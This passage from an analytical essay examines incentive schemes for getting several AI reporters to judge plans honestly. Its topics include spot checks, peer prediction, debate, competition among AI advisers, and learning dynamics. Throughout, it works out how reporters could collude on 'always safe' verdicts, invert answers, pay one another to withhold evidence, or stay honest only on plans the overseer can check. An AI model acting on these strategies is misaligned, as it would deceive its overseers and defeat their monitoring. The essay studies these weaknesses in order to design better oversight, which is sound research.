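| Agreement | more than 68.75% | "Always safe" is no longer an equilibrium |

A better scoring rule doesn't close the gap. The rule that subtracts agreement across different plans gives no reward for always reporting "safe", so checking 16.7% of reports is again enough to remove that equilibrium. But the reporters can still coordinate on the plans' titles, and removing the equilibrium where they do so requires checking 68.75%. Gao and colleagues considered every peer-scoring scheme they knew of that works for any number of agents above two and doesn't require knowing the signal probabilities. Under mild conditions, each of these schemes needs at least as many checks to make the honest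 equilibrium the best one for everybody as a flat fee needs to make honesty dominant. They also used a flat-fee system for peer grading in a large class over three years, and report that it worked well.

The flat fee has its own drawback, because the incentive shrinks as the overseer checks fewer reports. If the overseer checks 1% of reports, a correct answer must earn almost 17 to justify an effort of 0.05. This may not matter for AI agents, whose rewards can be large at no expense.

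More seriously, the analysis assumes evaluators treat every item alike. An overseer can check only plans that are simple enough. If the reporters can recognise those plans, they can be honest about them and say "safe" about all the others, where the effective rate of checking is zero. The overseer would then see a perfect record on every plan it checked.

### Starting from one checked reporter

If the overseer insists on rewarding agreement, it can still check less often overall by using different rates for identical reporters. Suppose it checks reporter 1 just over 62.5% of the time. Honesty is then reporter 1's best choice whatever the others do. Reporter 2 can work this out, so even if reporter 3 always says "safe", reporter 2 has an honest colleague half the time and needs a check rate of only 34.8%. Reporter 3 now has two honest colleagues and needs no checks. Honesty is the only equilibrium,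 and the average rate is about 32%, compared with 62.5% if all three face the same rate. The economist Eyal Winter showed in 2004 that paying identical members of a team differently can be the cheapest way to make effort by everyone the only equilibrium.

Luca de Alfaro and colleagues took the idea further in a 2015 peer-grading scheme, which Gao and colleagues describe. The scheme arranges graders in a tree, checks only the top layer, and scores each lower layer against the one above it. In the three-reporter example, the overseer would check reporter 1 at any positive rate and pay it a flat fee when not checking, pay reporter 2 for matching reporter 1, and pay reporter 3 for matching reporter 2. Reporter 1 does best by being honest, so reporter 2 earns 0.68 by being honest instead of 0.32, and the same then holds for reporter 3.

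This argument works only if each reporter knows its place in the tree. The tree also does not prevent pacts between reporters. Reporters 2 and 3 together control the majority. If both always say "safe", reporter 2's average reward falls from 0.68 to 0.5, but reporter 3's rises from 0.68 to 1, so reporter 3 could compensate reporter 2 and still gain.

Goel and Faltings (2018), in *Deep Bayesian Trust*, replace matching with an estimate of each reporter's accuracy. Suppose checks have shown that reporter 1 is right 80% of the time in both states, and reporter 2 has judged many of the same plans. Let *a* be the probability that reporter 2 says "safe" about a safe plan, and *b* the probability that it says "safe" about an unsafe one. When reporter 1 says "safe", the plan is safe with probability 0.8, so

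- 0.8*a* + 0.2*b* is how often reporter 2 says "safe" when reporter 1 says "safe";
- 0.2*a* + 0.8*b* is how often reporter 2 says "safe" when reporter 1 says "unsafe".

The overseer observes both frequencies, solves for *a* and *b*, and gives reporter 2 a reward of *a* − *b*. If reporter 2 is honest, the frequencies are 0.68 and 0.32, which give *a* = 0.8, *b* = 0.2 and a reward of 0.6. Reporter 2 gets 0 if it always reports "safe" and −0.6 if it inverts its reports.

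Reporter 1 doesn't have to be honest for this to work. If it inverts its signals, the checks show that it is right 20% of the time, the overseer changes the coefficients to match, and an honest reporter 2 still earns 0.6. Honesty is therefore dominant among strategies that treat all plans alike. The overseer can then use reporter 2's answers to estimate the accuracy of further reporters, skipping anyone whose reports are unrelated to the truth. In simulations by Goel and Faltings, giving five workers 30 questions with known answers was enough to start a chain that reached 25, then 125, then 625 more workers.

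The equations assume that reporters err independently given the true state, which may not hold for similar AI systems. Suppose reporter 2 is a near-copy of reporter 1 and always agrees with it. The two frequencies are then 1 and 0, which gives *a* = 1.33, *b* = −0.33 and a reward of 1.67. An overseer would notice a probability above 1, but a weaker correlation would only make reporter 2 look more accurate than it is. A reporter that can predict a colleague's mistakes also earns more by repeating them than by correcting them.

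### Evidence that a reporter can withhold but not forge

If reporters all know the state, care only about reward, and can send any report in any state, the overseer can do no better than give the same verdict in every state. Hard evidence removes this limit because reporters cannot send some messages when the plan is safe.

For example, suppose the plan is a computer program, and it is unsafe if some input makes it leak private data. A reporter that finds such an input can hide it but can't fake one, because the overseer can run the program on any input submitted. Suppose each of three reporters finds the flaw in an unsafe program with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The overseer approves the program unless somebody submits a working input, and pays 1 for each working input. A reporter that has found one then does better by submitting it, whatever the others do. In the only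 equilibrium, the overseer approves all safe programs and 0.8% of unsafe ones (0.2³). The overseer doesn't need a proof of safety, because any reporter that had found a flaw would gain by revealing it, so silence is evidence that the program is safe.

Navin Kartik and Olivier Tercieux derived the general condition in a 2012 paper. It relaxes Maskin monotonicity by allowing the right outcome to change between two states even if nobody's preferences do, as long as the available evidence changes in a way the mechanism can use. The condition is necessary for full implementation and, together with no veto power, sufficient, according to Lombardi and Yoshihara's *Partially-honest Nash Implementation* (2011). Kartik and Tercieux also obtained a positive result for three or more agents when forgery is possible but costly. Also in 2012, Elchanan Ben-Porath and Barton Lipman studied which goals a designer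 can reach when agents can support their claims with partial proofs.

Evidence helps only where it exists and the overseer can recognise it. An input that makes a program crash or leak data meets both conditions, but there may be no comparable demonstration that a long-term plan is unwise. The bonus must also exceed what each reporter gains from silence. If approval of an unsafe program is worth 10 to each of three reporters, a single bonus of 11, shared among those who submit evidence, makes silence unstable, because any one of them would rather submit alone and take the 11. But the three together earn 30 by withholding the evidence and 11 by submitting it, so they would all be better off with a binding agreement to withhold it.

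Competition authorities get evidence against cartels by sparing the first member to confess. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) propose the same for AI agents. The first agent to report a pact and hand over logs of it would escape the penalty. The threat of being reported works only if such logs exist, so it may not deter agents that coordinate without communicating.

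### A slight preference for honesty

Economists usually assume that agents are indifferent between the truth and a lie that brings the same outcome. Dutta and Sen (2011), in *Nash Implementation with Partially Honest Individuals*, assume instead that at least one agent is *partially honest*. Such an agent lies if lying brings an outcome it prefers, and otherwise strictly prefers to announce the true state.

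Maskin monotonicity is no longer necessary when at least one agent is partially honest. If there are at least three agents and all of them know the state, the designer can then fully implement any target that satisfies the no-veto-power condition, even without knowing which agents are partially honest.

The mechanism is Maskin's, changed so that a lone dissenter can never alter the result. Suppose three reporters know that a plan is unsafe but all announce that it is safe. A partially honest reporter loses nothing by switching to the truth and so will switch, which means the unanimous lie is not an equilibrium. The other two still agree on the lie, but either of them could now change its report, trigger the contest of numbers and take its favourite outcome. When outcomes include money that each wants for itself, at least one of them would do so, so this is not an equilibrium either.

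The second step relies on a contest with no best choice, the part of Maskin's mechanism that critics found least convincing. Dutta and Sen avoid this contest when every agent is partially honest and the outcomes satisfy a further condition, which standard models of trade meet. Announcing the truth is then strictly dominant. Matsushima reached similar results in 2008, again with small fines, assuming that every agent slightly dislikes lying. His results cover both private and complete information.

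For the three reporters with noisy signals, even a tiny dislike of lying can be enough to remove the unwanted equilibria if each reporter states its signal twice. The overseer uses each first statement only to score a colleague's second statement, and bases the verdict on the second statements. A reporter's first statement affects neither its own reward nor the verdict, so the dislike of lying makes that statement honest. The second statement then earns 0.68 on average if it is honest and 0.32 if it is not. Honesty is therefore the only equilibrium, provided that every reporter has this dislike and has already looked at the plan. Because a preference for honesty ties the words "safe" and "unsafe" to their ordinary meanings, the scheme removes even the inverted equilibrium, which rewards alone could not remove when both states were equally likely.

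The same tiny dislike of lying would have no effect under the original payment for matching, where a reporter that leaves "always safe" loses its entire reward. A designer has to ensure that a reporter loses nothing by being honest at the point where honesty is needed. Two motives can undermine this design. If looking at the plan takes effort, a reporter may skip it and have no signal to report honestly. And if the reporters agree to say "safe" in their first statements, each raises a colleague's reward from 0.68 to 1, which outweighs a tiny dislike of lying.

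Lombardi and Yoshihara show that partial honesty is not enough, in general, to implement the rule that selects every outcome where nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. They also find that a weaker version of monotonicity is again required if agents report only their own preferences and those of one neighbour, so some of the benefit depends on asking each agent about everyone's preferences. If an overseer's three AI reporters are copies of one model, they probably all have the preference for honesty or all lack it, so adding copies does little to make it safer to assume that at least one is honest.

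### Debate and other zero-sum designs

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue opposing cases before a human judge, who picks a winner. Each system is rewarded only for winning, so the debate is a *zero-sum game*, in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

All equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game have the same value. Let *V*(*x*, *y*) be the probability that debater A wins when A uses strategy *x* and B uses strategy *y*, and suppose that (*x*, *y*) and (*x*′, *y*′) are both equilibria. Then

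*V*(*x*, *y*) ≥ *V*(*x*′, *y*) ≥ *V*(*x*′, *y*′).

The first inequality holds because A cannot gain by leaving the first equilibrium, and the second because B cannot gain by leaving the second. Swapping the two equilibria gives the reverse comparison, so their values are equal. Neither debater can therefore prefer one equilibrium to another, whereas the reporters preferred "always safe" to honesty. The debaters also cannot agree on anything that raises both their chances of winning.

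The value of the debate game measures how often each debater wins, but the overseer cares about the verdict. Suppose each debater chooses which answer to defend. If they choose the same answer, the judge accepts it and picks the winner by coin toss. If they differ, the judge favours the correct answer with probability *q*. Both debaters do best by defending the correct answer when *q* is above one half, and the wrong answer when *q* is below one half. If the question is beyond the judge, so that *q* is exactly one half, every combination of answers is an equilibrium. In all of these equilibria each debater wins half the time, although the verdict may always be right or always be wrong.

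Assigning each debater a fixed side removes the overseer's equilibrium selection problem if both debaters know the true state. When A must argue "safe" and B must argue "unsafe", A wins exactly when the verdict is "safe". Each state is then a separate zero-sum game whose value is the probability of a "safe" verdict, so that probability is the same in every equilibrium of the game. The verdict may still be wrong. If the debaters can make the same arguments about safe and unsafe plans, and the judge responds to them in the same way, the two games are identical and a "safe" verdict is equally likely in both states. Debate therefore depends on the true side having an advantage, such as evidence or a refutation that the judge can follow. Irving and his co-authors hoped for this advantage when they suggested that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

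The equal-value theorem also applies only to two-player games. Suppose that whenever one of three reporters disagrees with the other two, it loses 2 and they gain 1 each. The rewards always sum to zero, so the reporters earn no more by all saying "safe" every time than by all being honest. Both are still equilibria, and so is inversion. Two reporters who always say "safe" also gain an average of 0.5 each at the expense of an honest third.

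### Coupled rewards for agents with opposite biases

Bergemann and colleagues use opposed interests differently, in an example where two agents act instead of reporting. Each chooses a number, such as the dose of a drug, and the human wants both numbers to equal the correct value θ. Both agents know θ, but agent *i* wants its own number to be θ + *b*ᵢ, where *b*ᵢ is its bias. The human's loss is the sum of the two squared errors. If the biases are 1 and −1 and the agents have no further incentives, they choose θ + 1 and θ − 1, and the loss is 2.

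The human doesn't know θ or the biases, but does know a curve that links them, so that each possible bias of agent 1 goes with exactly one bias of agent 2. The curve slopes downwards through zero, which means that the agents always lean in opposite directions. The human adds rewards that depend only on the difference between the two numbers. These rewards contain a parameter η, which the human can make as small as it likes. The resulting game has one Nash equilibrium, in which

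*a*₁ = θ − (η/2)(*b*₂ − *b*₁) and *a*₂ = θ + (η/2)(*b*₂ − *b*₁).

With biases of 1 and −1 and η = 0.1, the agents choose θ + 0.1 and θ − 0.1, and the loss falls from 2 to 0.02.

When the human knows that the biases are exactly opposite, each agent receives a penalty of 4.5 times the squared difference between the numbers. The penalty pulls the two numbers together, and the agents' opposite biases keep both numbers close to θ. If the agents cared only about the penalty, they could settle on any common number. In the general case, the remaining difference also reveals how large each bias is, and the rewards correct for it.

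The result concerns agents that each maximise their own payoff. For any curve, the two rewards add up to −(1/η − 1) times the squared difference, so a shift of both numbers by the same amount leaves their sum unchanged. A pair that maximised its joint payoff would therefore move the average of its numbers away from θ by the average of its biases. This is harmless for biases of 1 and −1, which average zero, but not for biases of 3 and −1:

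| Biases | Loss without coupled rewards | Loss in equilibrium, η = 0.1 | Loss if the pair maximises its joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| 3 and −1 | 10 | 0.08 | 2.02 |

The second row uses a curve on which agent 2's bias is always a third the size of agent 1's. The joint plan in that row moves both numbers to about θ + 1. Agent 1 gains 5.06 from the plan and agent 2 loses 2.72, so the two would adopt it only if agent 1 compensated agent 2 or both cared about their total payoff.

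This fix also works only if the curve is right. If the human sets the fines for opposite biases but both agents have a bias of 1, they both choose θ + 1, pay no fine, and leave the loss at 2. Bergemann and colleagues leave open how to design the rewards when the biases can take any combination of values.

### Competition to influence a user

Biases that cancel also support a guarantee for AI systems that only give advice. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) consider a user who consults several AI systems before making a decision. Each AI cares about the decision, but none has exactly the same preferences as the user. The key assumption is that some weighted average of the AIs' utilities, plus a constant, is within a small error ε of the user's utility. In one example, a doctor consults several medical AIs, each of which wants good treatment but also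 favours one manufacturer's drugs. If every manufacturer has an AI in the market, the favouritism cancels out in the average. It would not cancel if all the AIs favoured expensive treatment.

Each AI first commits to a *conversation rule*, which fixes how it will respond to anything the user says. The user knows these rules, questions the AIs in the way that serves her best, and acts on what she learns. If a perfectly aligned AI could lead her to the best decision the available information allows, then in every Nash equilibrium among the AIs, her expected utility is at most 2ε below what that aligned AI could give her.

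To prove this for ε = 0, suppose some equilibrium gave the user less utility than an aligned AI would. If any one of the AIs switched to the aligned AI's conversation rule, the user would make a better decision, and it would be the same decision whichever AI switched. This would raise her utility and therefore the weighted average of the AIs' utilities, so at least one AI would gain by switching, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

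The guarantee covers all equilibria, as full implementation requires, but the game differs from the majority vote. The AIs care about the decision, so the proof that an uninformative equilibrium exists doesn't apply to them. The user also adapts to the AIs' rules instead of applying a fixed rule. If an AI inverted everything it said, she would know and would reverse its answers.

Collina and colleagues analyse two further versions. In one, the user tests all the AIs and then relies only on the one that serves her best. The same bound then holds even if an aligned AI could not lead her to the ideal decision. In the other, she follows a fixed procedure in which she honestly reports her current estimates in each round and then chooses better-looking actions with higher probability. This is closer to an overseer with a fixed rule. In this version, the bound has an additional error term, which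 is small if an aligned AI could teach her roughly how good each action is.

These results cover only one AI changing its rule at a time. If two AIs each tell the user everything they know, neither can hide anything from her by acting alone, so full disclosure is an equilibrium, but they could still hide something by acting together. Collina and colleagues also acknowledge that they assume the user draws correct inferences from all the conversation rules and the AIs find an equilibrium of a very complex game.

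They tested the assumption about weighted averages with language models. For 1,000 ethical scenarios, they produced 100 AI judges by rewording one prompt, and compared their scores with those of a simulated human. The best weighted average had about 52% less error than the best single judge. For film ratings, which they compared with those of real viewers, it had about 71% less. A simple average did worse on the films than the best single AI, but the theorem requires only that suitable weights exist, not that anyone knows them. The ethical test is weaker because the simulated human was the same language model with the original prompt, so a bias shared by the judges and the simulated human would not have counted as error.

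## Which equilibrium will be reached: theory and simulations of learning

If the overseer cannot check any plans and the reporters care only about their rewards, an uninformative equilibrium always remains. The safety of the scheme then depends on how likely the reporters are to reach that equilibrium. Some game theorists study this by asking which equilibrium sensible players would choose, while others model how players adjust their behaviour over time.

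### Payoffs, risk and salience

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten set out two criteria for choosing between equilibria in a 1988 book. One equilibrium *payoff-dominates* another if every player earns more in it. In a symmetric game between two players with two strategies each, an equilibrium *risk-dominates* another if its strategy is the better reply to an opponent who is equally likely to use either strategy. The original scheme compares each reporter with one colleague at a time, so both criteria apply to each pair.

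Always saying "safe" does better than honesty on both criteria. When everyone does it, each reporter gets a payoff of 1, compared with 0.68 when everyone is honest. Against a colleague who is equally likely to be honest or to always say "safe", a reporter who always says "safe" gets 0.75 and an honest one gets 0.59.

The criteria can also select different equilibria. Suppose that examining a plan costs 0.10 under the scheme that subtracts agreement across different plans. Honest reporters then earn 0.08 each and reporters that always say "safe" without looking earn nothing, so honesty is payoff-dominant. But a reporter that thinks its colleague is only 50% likely to be honest expects to lose 0.01 by examining the plan, so "always safe" is risk-dominant. Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance in such cases, but Harsanyi abandoned that priority in 1995. We therefore can't predict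 that reporters will be honest just because honesty is the best-paid equilibrium.

Neither criterion separates honesty from inversion, because the two earn the same reward and each earns 0.5 against an even mixture of both. Thomas Schelling's 1960 idea of a *focal point* is more useful here. Schelling asked people where they would go to meet somebody in New York if they could not communicate, and many chose Grand Central Station at noon. The payoffs didn't favour the station, but people expected each other to think of it. Honesty is focal in a similar way, because the overseer asks for it and the reporters know what "safe" ordinarily means. But "always safe" may be focal too, particularly if the reporters have learned that people usually hope for that answer. The overseer can't tell from the rewards which is more salient, so it has to find out how the reporters think.

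### The tipping point

Suppose a share *x* of a reporter's colleagues always say "safe" and the rest are honest. A reporter that has seen "unsafe" expects a random colleague to say "unsafe" with probability 0.68(1 − *x*). Honesty is its better reply only if

0.68(1 − *x*) > 0.5,

which means that *x* must be below 26.5%. Above that level, even a reporter that would rather be honest earns more by saying "safe", and each one that switches strengthens the case for the others. Honesty has the smaller *basin of attraction*, the set of starting points from which play moves towards it.

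For honest reporters that agree with probability *q*, the tipping point is 1 − 1/(2*q*). It is 14% if each reporter is right 70% of the time and 39% if each is right 90% of the time, so honesty is most fragile on hard questions. If the reporters were identical and always received the same signal, the tipping point would be 50%. Independent errors make agreement better evidence, but under this reward they also make honesty easier to dislodge.

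The tipping point also depends on the scoring scheme and on the convention that competes with honesty:

| Reward | Competing convention | Honesty pays more if the convention's share is below |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a colleague | Always "safe" | 26% |
| Matching, looking costs 0.05 | Always "safe" without looking | 19% |
| Agreement on the same plan minus agreement across plans | Always "safe" | 100% |
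| The same, looking costs 0.05 | Always "safe" without looking | 72% |
| The same, looking costs 0.10 | Always "safe" without looking | 44% |
| Agreement on the same plan minus agreement across plans | "Safe" if the title has an even number of letters | 26% |

Subtracting agreement across plans from the reward removes the advantage of constant reports. But honesty is exactly as fragile against the title convention under the new reward as it was against "always safe" under the original one.

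### Occasional lapses

Reporters sometimes make mistakes or experiment, and enough of these deviations in a row can carry them past the tipping point. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied a finite population in which successful strategies spread but individuals occasionally switch at random. They found that in symmetric games with two strategies and two strict equilibria, the risk-dominant equilibrium prevails in the long run. Peyton Young reached a similar conclusion that year for players who respond to a sample of past play.

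They count how many reporters must lapse at once to move the population from one equilibrium to the other. With 100 reporters and the original reward, about 27 simultaneous lapses are enough to move it from honesty to "always safe", while about 73 are needed to move it back. If lapses are rare, 73 at once are so much less likely than 27 that the population spends nearly all its time at "always safe".

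For a large group, though, this long run may be too long to matter. If each of the 100 reporters lapses in 1% of rounds, 27 lapse together about once in 10³⁰ rounds. A group of three is far less stable. Suppose each reporter responds to the strategies its colleagues used in the previous round. If one honest reporter lapses into "always safe", the other two switch to it in the next round, and all three use it the round after. Such a lapse happens in about 3% of rounds. To return to honesty, all three must lapse at once, which happens once in a million rounds.

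The prediction also assumes that lapses towards honesty and lapses away from it are equally likely. If a lapse towards honesty has a small probability ε and a lapse away from it has probability ε³, then the probability of 27 lapses away from honesty is of the order of ε⁸¹, while the probability of 73 lapses towards it is of the order of ε⁷³, which is larger. Honesty then prevails in the group of 100. A trained disposition to be honest could therefore change the outcome even if it only affects which mistakes the reporters make.

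### Populations that copy what pays

*Replicator dynamics*, a model from evolutionary biology, describes a large population whose members gradually switch to strategies that earn more. If *x*ₖ is the share using strategy *k*, *U*ₖ what that strategy earns and *A* the population's average, then

d*x*ₖ/d*t* = *x*ₖ(*U*ₖ − *A*).

In the running example, if reporters can choose only between honesty and "always safe", the honest share grows when it starts above 73.5% and shrinks when it starts below.

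Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes (2016), in *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics*, applied this model to students who grade each other's work online. They used 325,523 assessments from 17 courses, covering 104 questions with two to five possible grades each. For each question, they estimated how strongly graders' opinions were related. They then simulated several scoring schemes, starting from 100 random mixtures of strategies, and measured how often the population became honest.

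Rewards for matching reports often led to uninformative reporting, as did Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's forecast scoring. In the simpler test cases that preceded the course data, populations that began at least half honest could still end with everyone giving the same grade. Schemes that compare reports across tasks did much better. With two possible grades, Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule led to honesty from every starting mixture of strategies. With more grades, the most robust practical scheme was *correlated agreement*, which rewards pairs of grades that occur together more often than they would by chance.

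The simulations also exposed a weakness in Jurca and Faltings's scheme, which pays a reporter most when all but one of its colleagues agree with it. Constant reporting is not an equilibrium there, but Shnayder and colleagues found that populations settled very close to it. In the four-reporter version with a large population, for example, "always safe" and "always unsafe" earn the same when 99.7% of reporters use the former and 0.3% the latter. "Always unsafe" earns more than "always safe" if its share falls below 0.3% and less if its share rises above that, so the population tends to return to this nearly unanimous mix.

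Reporters can also learn to discard only part of their information. In a test case with three grades, two of which graders often confused, a direct extension of Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule rewarded graders more for reporting those two grades as one than for reporting honestly. The population learned to merge the two grades from almost every starting point.

Shnayder and colleagues left out strategies that swap the grades' names, calling them unnatural, so their simulations don't test inversion. They also estimated graders' opinions from the grades students submitted, so they would have counted any careless grades as honest opinions.

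Honesty under matching rewards is even less stable when reporters have finely graded impressions but can give only two answers. Frongillo and colleagues suppose that each reporter sees a number that is the sum of a shared part and an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The designer asks reporters to say "high" above some cut-off and "low" below it. If the cut-off is 0.1, a reporter that sees 0.11 should say "high". But it thinks there is slightly less than a 50% chance that a colleague's number is above 0.1, so it does better by saying "low". When reporters just above the cut-off switch, the effective cut-off rises, perhaps to 0.13, and reporters just above that have the same reason to switch. Eventually everyone says "low". If the cut-off starts below zero, it falls until everyone says "high", and it stays put only if it starts at exactly zero. Honesty's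 basin of attraction is therefore a single point, compared with 26% of the starting mixtures in the simple example.

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule reverses the drift. Reporters move back to zero from any finite cut-off, so their reports stay informative. But they then call half of the items "high", whatever the designer asked for. If an overseer wanted reporters to call only the most dangerous 5% of plans "unsafe", the reward would push them towards calling half of the plans "unsafe".

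### Reporters that learn from their own rewards

An AI reporter may also learn individually, by tracking what each strategy would have earned so far. A common standard for such learners is *no regret*, which means that their long-run average payoff is about what the best single strategy would have earned against the same opponents.

Feng, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, show that no-regret learning does not guarantee honesty. For any scheme that scores two reporters on a fixed number of recent reports, some no-regret learners never become honest. In their proof, the two reporters ignore what they see and follow a sequence of answers chosen in advance so that no fixed strategy would have done appreciably better.

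They obtain a positive result for a narrower class of learners, whose choices depend only on the total each strategy would have earned. Two reporters judge a series of similar plans and earn 1 for agreeing on the current plan, minus 1 if the report matches the colleague's previous one. In round *t*, a reporter that always says "safe" therefore earns

[colleague says "safe" in round *t*] − [colleague said "safe" in round *t* − 1],

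where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. When these rewards are added up, all the terms cancel except the first and last, so the total never leaves the range from −1 to 1. The totals for honesty and inversion always add up to zero, so when one falls the other rises by the same amount. Once both reporters have built up a large total for the same one of these two strategies, each has more reason to continue with it.

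Feng and colleagues prove that both learners end up honest or both end up inverting if their signals are positively correlated and they commit strongly enough to whatever has earned most. They count either outcome as a success, because an overseer with a little outside information could tell which has occurred. But an overseer who applies a fixed majority rule gets the best possible accuracy if both are honest and the worst possible if both invert. The running example's signals are symmetric, so swapping "safe" and "unsafe" in every signal turns one outcome into the other. Learners that start with no preference therefore reach each outcome with probability one half. If an overseer uses several separate pairs of learners, some pairs may become honest while others invert.

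Their simulations add little support. They ran each learning method 400 times for 800 rounds, but they acknowledge in their revised paper that the simulated signals violated the theorem's assumption about correlation. Their measure of convergence also counted pairs that settled on the same uninformative strategy.

### Full implementation for simple learners

A designer doesn't need to predict where learners will settle if every outcome they could settle on gives the right answer. Many simple learning rules lead to a *correlated equilibrium*. This is a pattern of joint behaviour that a mediator could produce by privately recommending an action to each player, where no player would gain by disobeying. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, but there are usually others, in which players coordinate on a shared signal. The title convention works this way, with the title in place of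 the mediator.

Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell showed in 2000 that players who use *regret matching* reach the set of correlated equilibria. Each player calculates how much more it would have earned by choosing another action in the past, and the larger the difference, the more often it chooses that action. It doesn't need to know the other players' preferences.

In *Correlated equilibrium implementation*, Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2025) construct a finite mechanism in which every correlated equilibrium gives the target outcome. It works if and only if the target is Maskin monotonic, the same condition as for Nash equilibrium, so the stronger guarantee rules out no additional targets. They assume that all the agents know the state and that the designer can use payments.

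They tested it on a trade between a buyer who values an object at 12 or 20 and a seller whose cost is 2 or 8. The designer wants a price of 6 if both numbers are low and 10 otherwise. Suppose the buyer's value is 12 and the seller's cost is 8, but both report a cost of 2. The seller would then lose 2 by selling at 6. The mechanism lets the seller object and sell half the quantity for 3, so that it loses only 1. A seller whose cost was 2 would earn 4 from the full sale and 2 from the half sale, so it would not object.

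Simulated traders using regret matching learned to report honestly in about 200 rounds. They typically took at least 2,500 rounds under Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues' earlier mechanism, and about 5,000 under an Abreu-Matsushima-style variant. The comparison covers only one of the four combinations of value and cost, and under all three mechanisms the traders made mistakes and paid penalties while learning. An overseer would therefore have to let reporters learn in a setting where errors are harmless.

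Banerjee and colleagues also point out that a unique correlated equilibrium survives small doubts about the other players, so their mechanism still works when agents have them. These results do not help with reporters that care only about reward, because such reporters violate monotonicity. Their learning can still lead to any of the equilibria described above.

### Anchoring reporters to a starting policy

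Reporters built from language models already have habits when the scoring begins. A designer can use those habits to select an equilibrium by penalising a reporter for moving away from its starting policy. Suppose a reporter maximises its expected reward minus λ times the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If π₀(*r*) is the probability with which it would originally have sent report *r*, and *u*(*r*) is the reward it now expects from that report, its best policy is

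π(*r*) ∝ π₀(*r*) · e^(*u*(*r*)/λ).

Reports that were unlikely at the start stay unlikely unless the reward for them is large compared with λ. In the original matching scheme with λ = 0.2, repeated adjustment from three starting policies leads to these results:

| Starting policy | "Safe" after seeing "safe" | "Unsafe" after seeing "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| Honest 90% of the time after either signal | 98% | 98% |
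| Honest 95% of the time after "safe", 60% after "unsafe" | almost 100% | 1% |
| Honest 10% of the time after either signal | 2% | 2% |

The matching reward amplifies whatever tendency the reporters share, so mostly honest reporters become more honest and mostly inverted ones become more inverted. Reporters that are somewhat reluctant to give bad news report most of the danger they see at first, but end up reporting almost none of it.

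*The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) used anchoring to get better answers from a language model. One copy of the model, the generator, is told to give either a correct or an incorrect answer and chooses one from a list. Another copy, the discriminator, sees the answer and guesses which kind the generator was told to give. Both win if the guess is right. Without an anchor, they could win with any shared code, including one that labels every wrong answer "correct". The anchor is a set of penalties for moving away from the model's original policies, which ties the code to the answers the model already tended to rate as correct.

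On several benchmarks, this method allowed LLaMA-7B to outperform the much larger LLaMA-65B and PaLM-540B. The anchor evidently contained useful information that ordinary ways of questioning the model had missed. But if the model starts with the same wrong belief in both roles, the procedure makes the two copies agree on the error. The case for anchoring in an oversight scheme therefore depends on evidence that the starting policy is honest about the kind of question being asked.

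### Whether isolated AIs can agree only on the truth

Some researchers expect capable AI systems to settle on honesty without such an anchor. *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (Negozio, 2025) proposes keeping several very different superintelligent systems in isolation and having them judge one another's proofs that they are safe to release. The systems cannot communicate directly or see one another's verdicts. The protocol looks for the largest group in which every pair agrees often enough, and treats that group's majority verdict as the truth. Systems gain reputation by agreeing with this verdict, and need a high reputation to be released.

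Negozio compares this to a professor whose students say they missed an exam because of a flat tyre. The professor separates them and asks each which tyre it was. Honest students will give the same answer, but liars have to guess. There are endless false accounts and only one true one, so Negozio considers truth the only focal point for systems that cannot communicate.

A theorem accompanying the protocol assumes that honest systems give the right verdict apart from independent errors, and that any pair with a dishonest member agrees exactly half the time. Under these assumptions, the probability that the honest systems form the only large consistent group approaches 1 as verdicts accumulate. For ten systems, with honest pairs agreeing 68% of the time as in the running example and an agreement threshold of 59%, 1,000 verdicts identify the honest group with a probability above 99.9%.

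But the assumption about dishonest pairs excludes the equilibria that matter most. Two honest systems agree 68% of the time. Two that invert their verdicts agree just as often, and two that approve every proof always agree. If five of eleven systems are honest and six approve everything, both groups pass the 59% threshold, and the protocol takes the six as its source of truth.

Systems can also coordinate on approving everything without communicating. Approval is one of only two constant answers to a yes-or-no question, and Negozio assumes that the systems want to be released, which approval achieves for all of them. Once most systems approve everything, an honest objector loses reputation. The number of possible lies is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to coordinate on one. Isolation makes some conventions harder to reach, such as an arbitrary code or a rule based on one of the many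 irrelevant features of a plan's title. It does less to prevent conventions that similar training makes obvious to every system, and language models do form conventions among themselves, as a later section describes.

Systems can also learn to coordinate without communicating. Idowu and colleagues cite a 2020 simulation by Emilio Calvano and others in which independent pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without exchanging messages. Those programs could respond to one another's prices, whereas Negozio's systems cannot see one another's verdicts.

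The engineer Eric Drexler makes the more modest claim that designers can avoid collusion, which he developed in a 2022 essay. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* applies the argument to systems that answer questions and examines what conditions would make collusion a losing strategy even for a completely selfish superintelligence. Drexler's answer is to use many systems with different knowledge, abilities and roles, which makes a successful pact harder to establish.

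Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this approach in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, an online supplement to their book on the dangers of superintelligence. They compare it to a few children governing a city of sociopaths by rewarding informers from a treasure chest, which works only until the sociopaths can take the chest. They argue that AIs helping people to build an aligned superintelligence would be giving up their last chance at power, so the incentive to collude would be strongest when the overseer most needed honest work. They also doubt that a monitor can be clever enough to understand the other systems' tricks without becoming dangerous itself.

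This is an argument from analogy, and it assumes that the AIs are already misaligned and could divide the gains between them. It does imply that any reward for informing must be worth more to each AI than its share of what the group could take. Drexler's argument is strongest when a single defector can expose the plot. Suppose each of eleven AIs would join a pact with probability 0.9, independently of the others. If one defector with checkable evidence is enough to stop the pact, all eleven must join for it to succeed, which happens 31% of the time. If the overseer follows a majority vote, only six must join, and the pact succeeds more than 99.9% of the time. Diversity makes the AIs' decisions more independent, but it cannot remove "always safe", which needs no pact.

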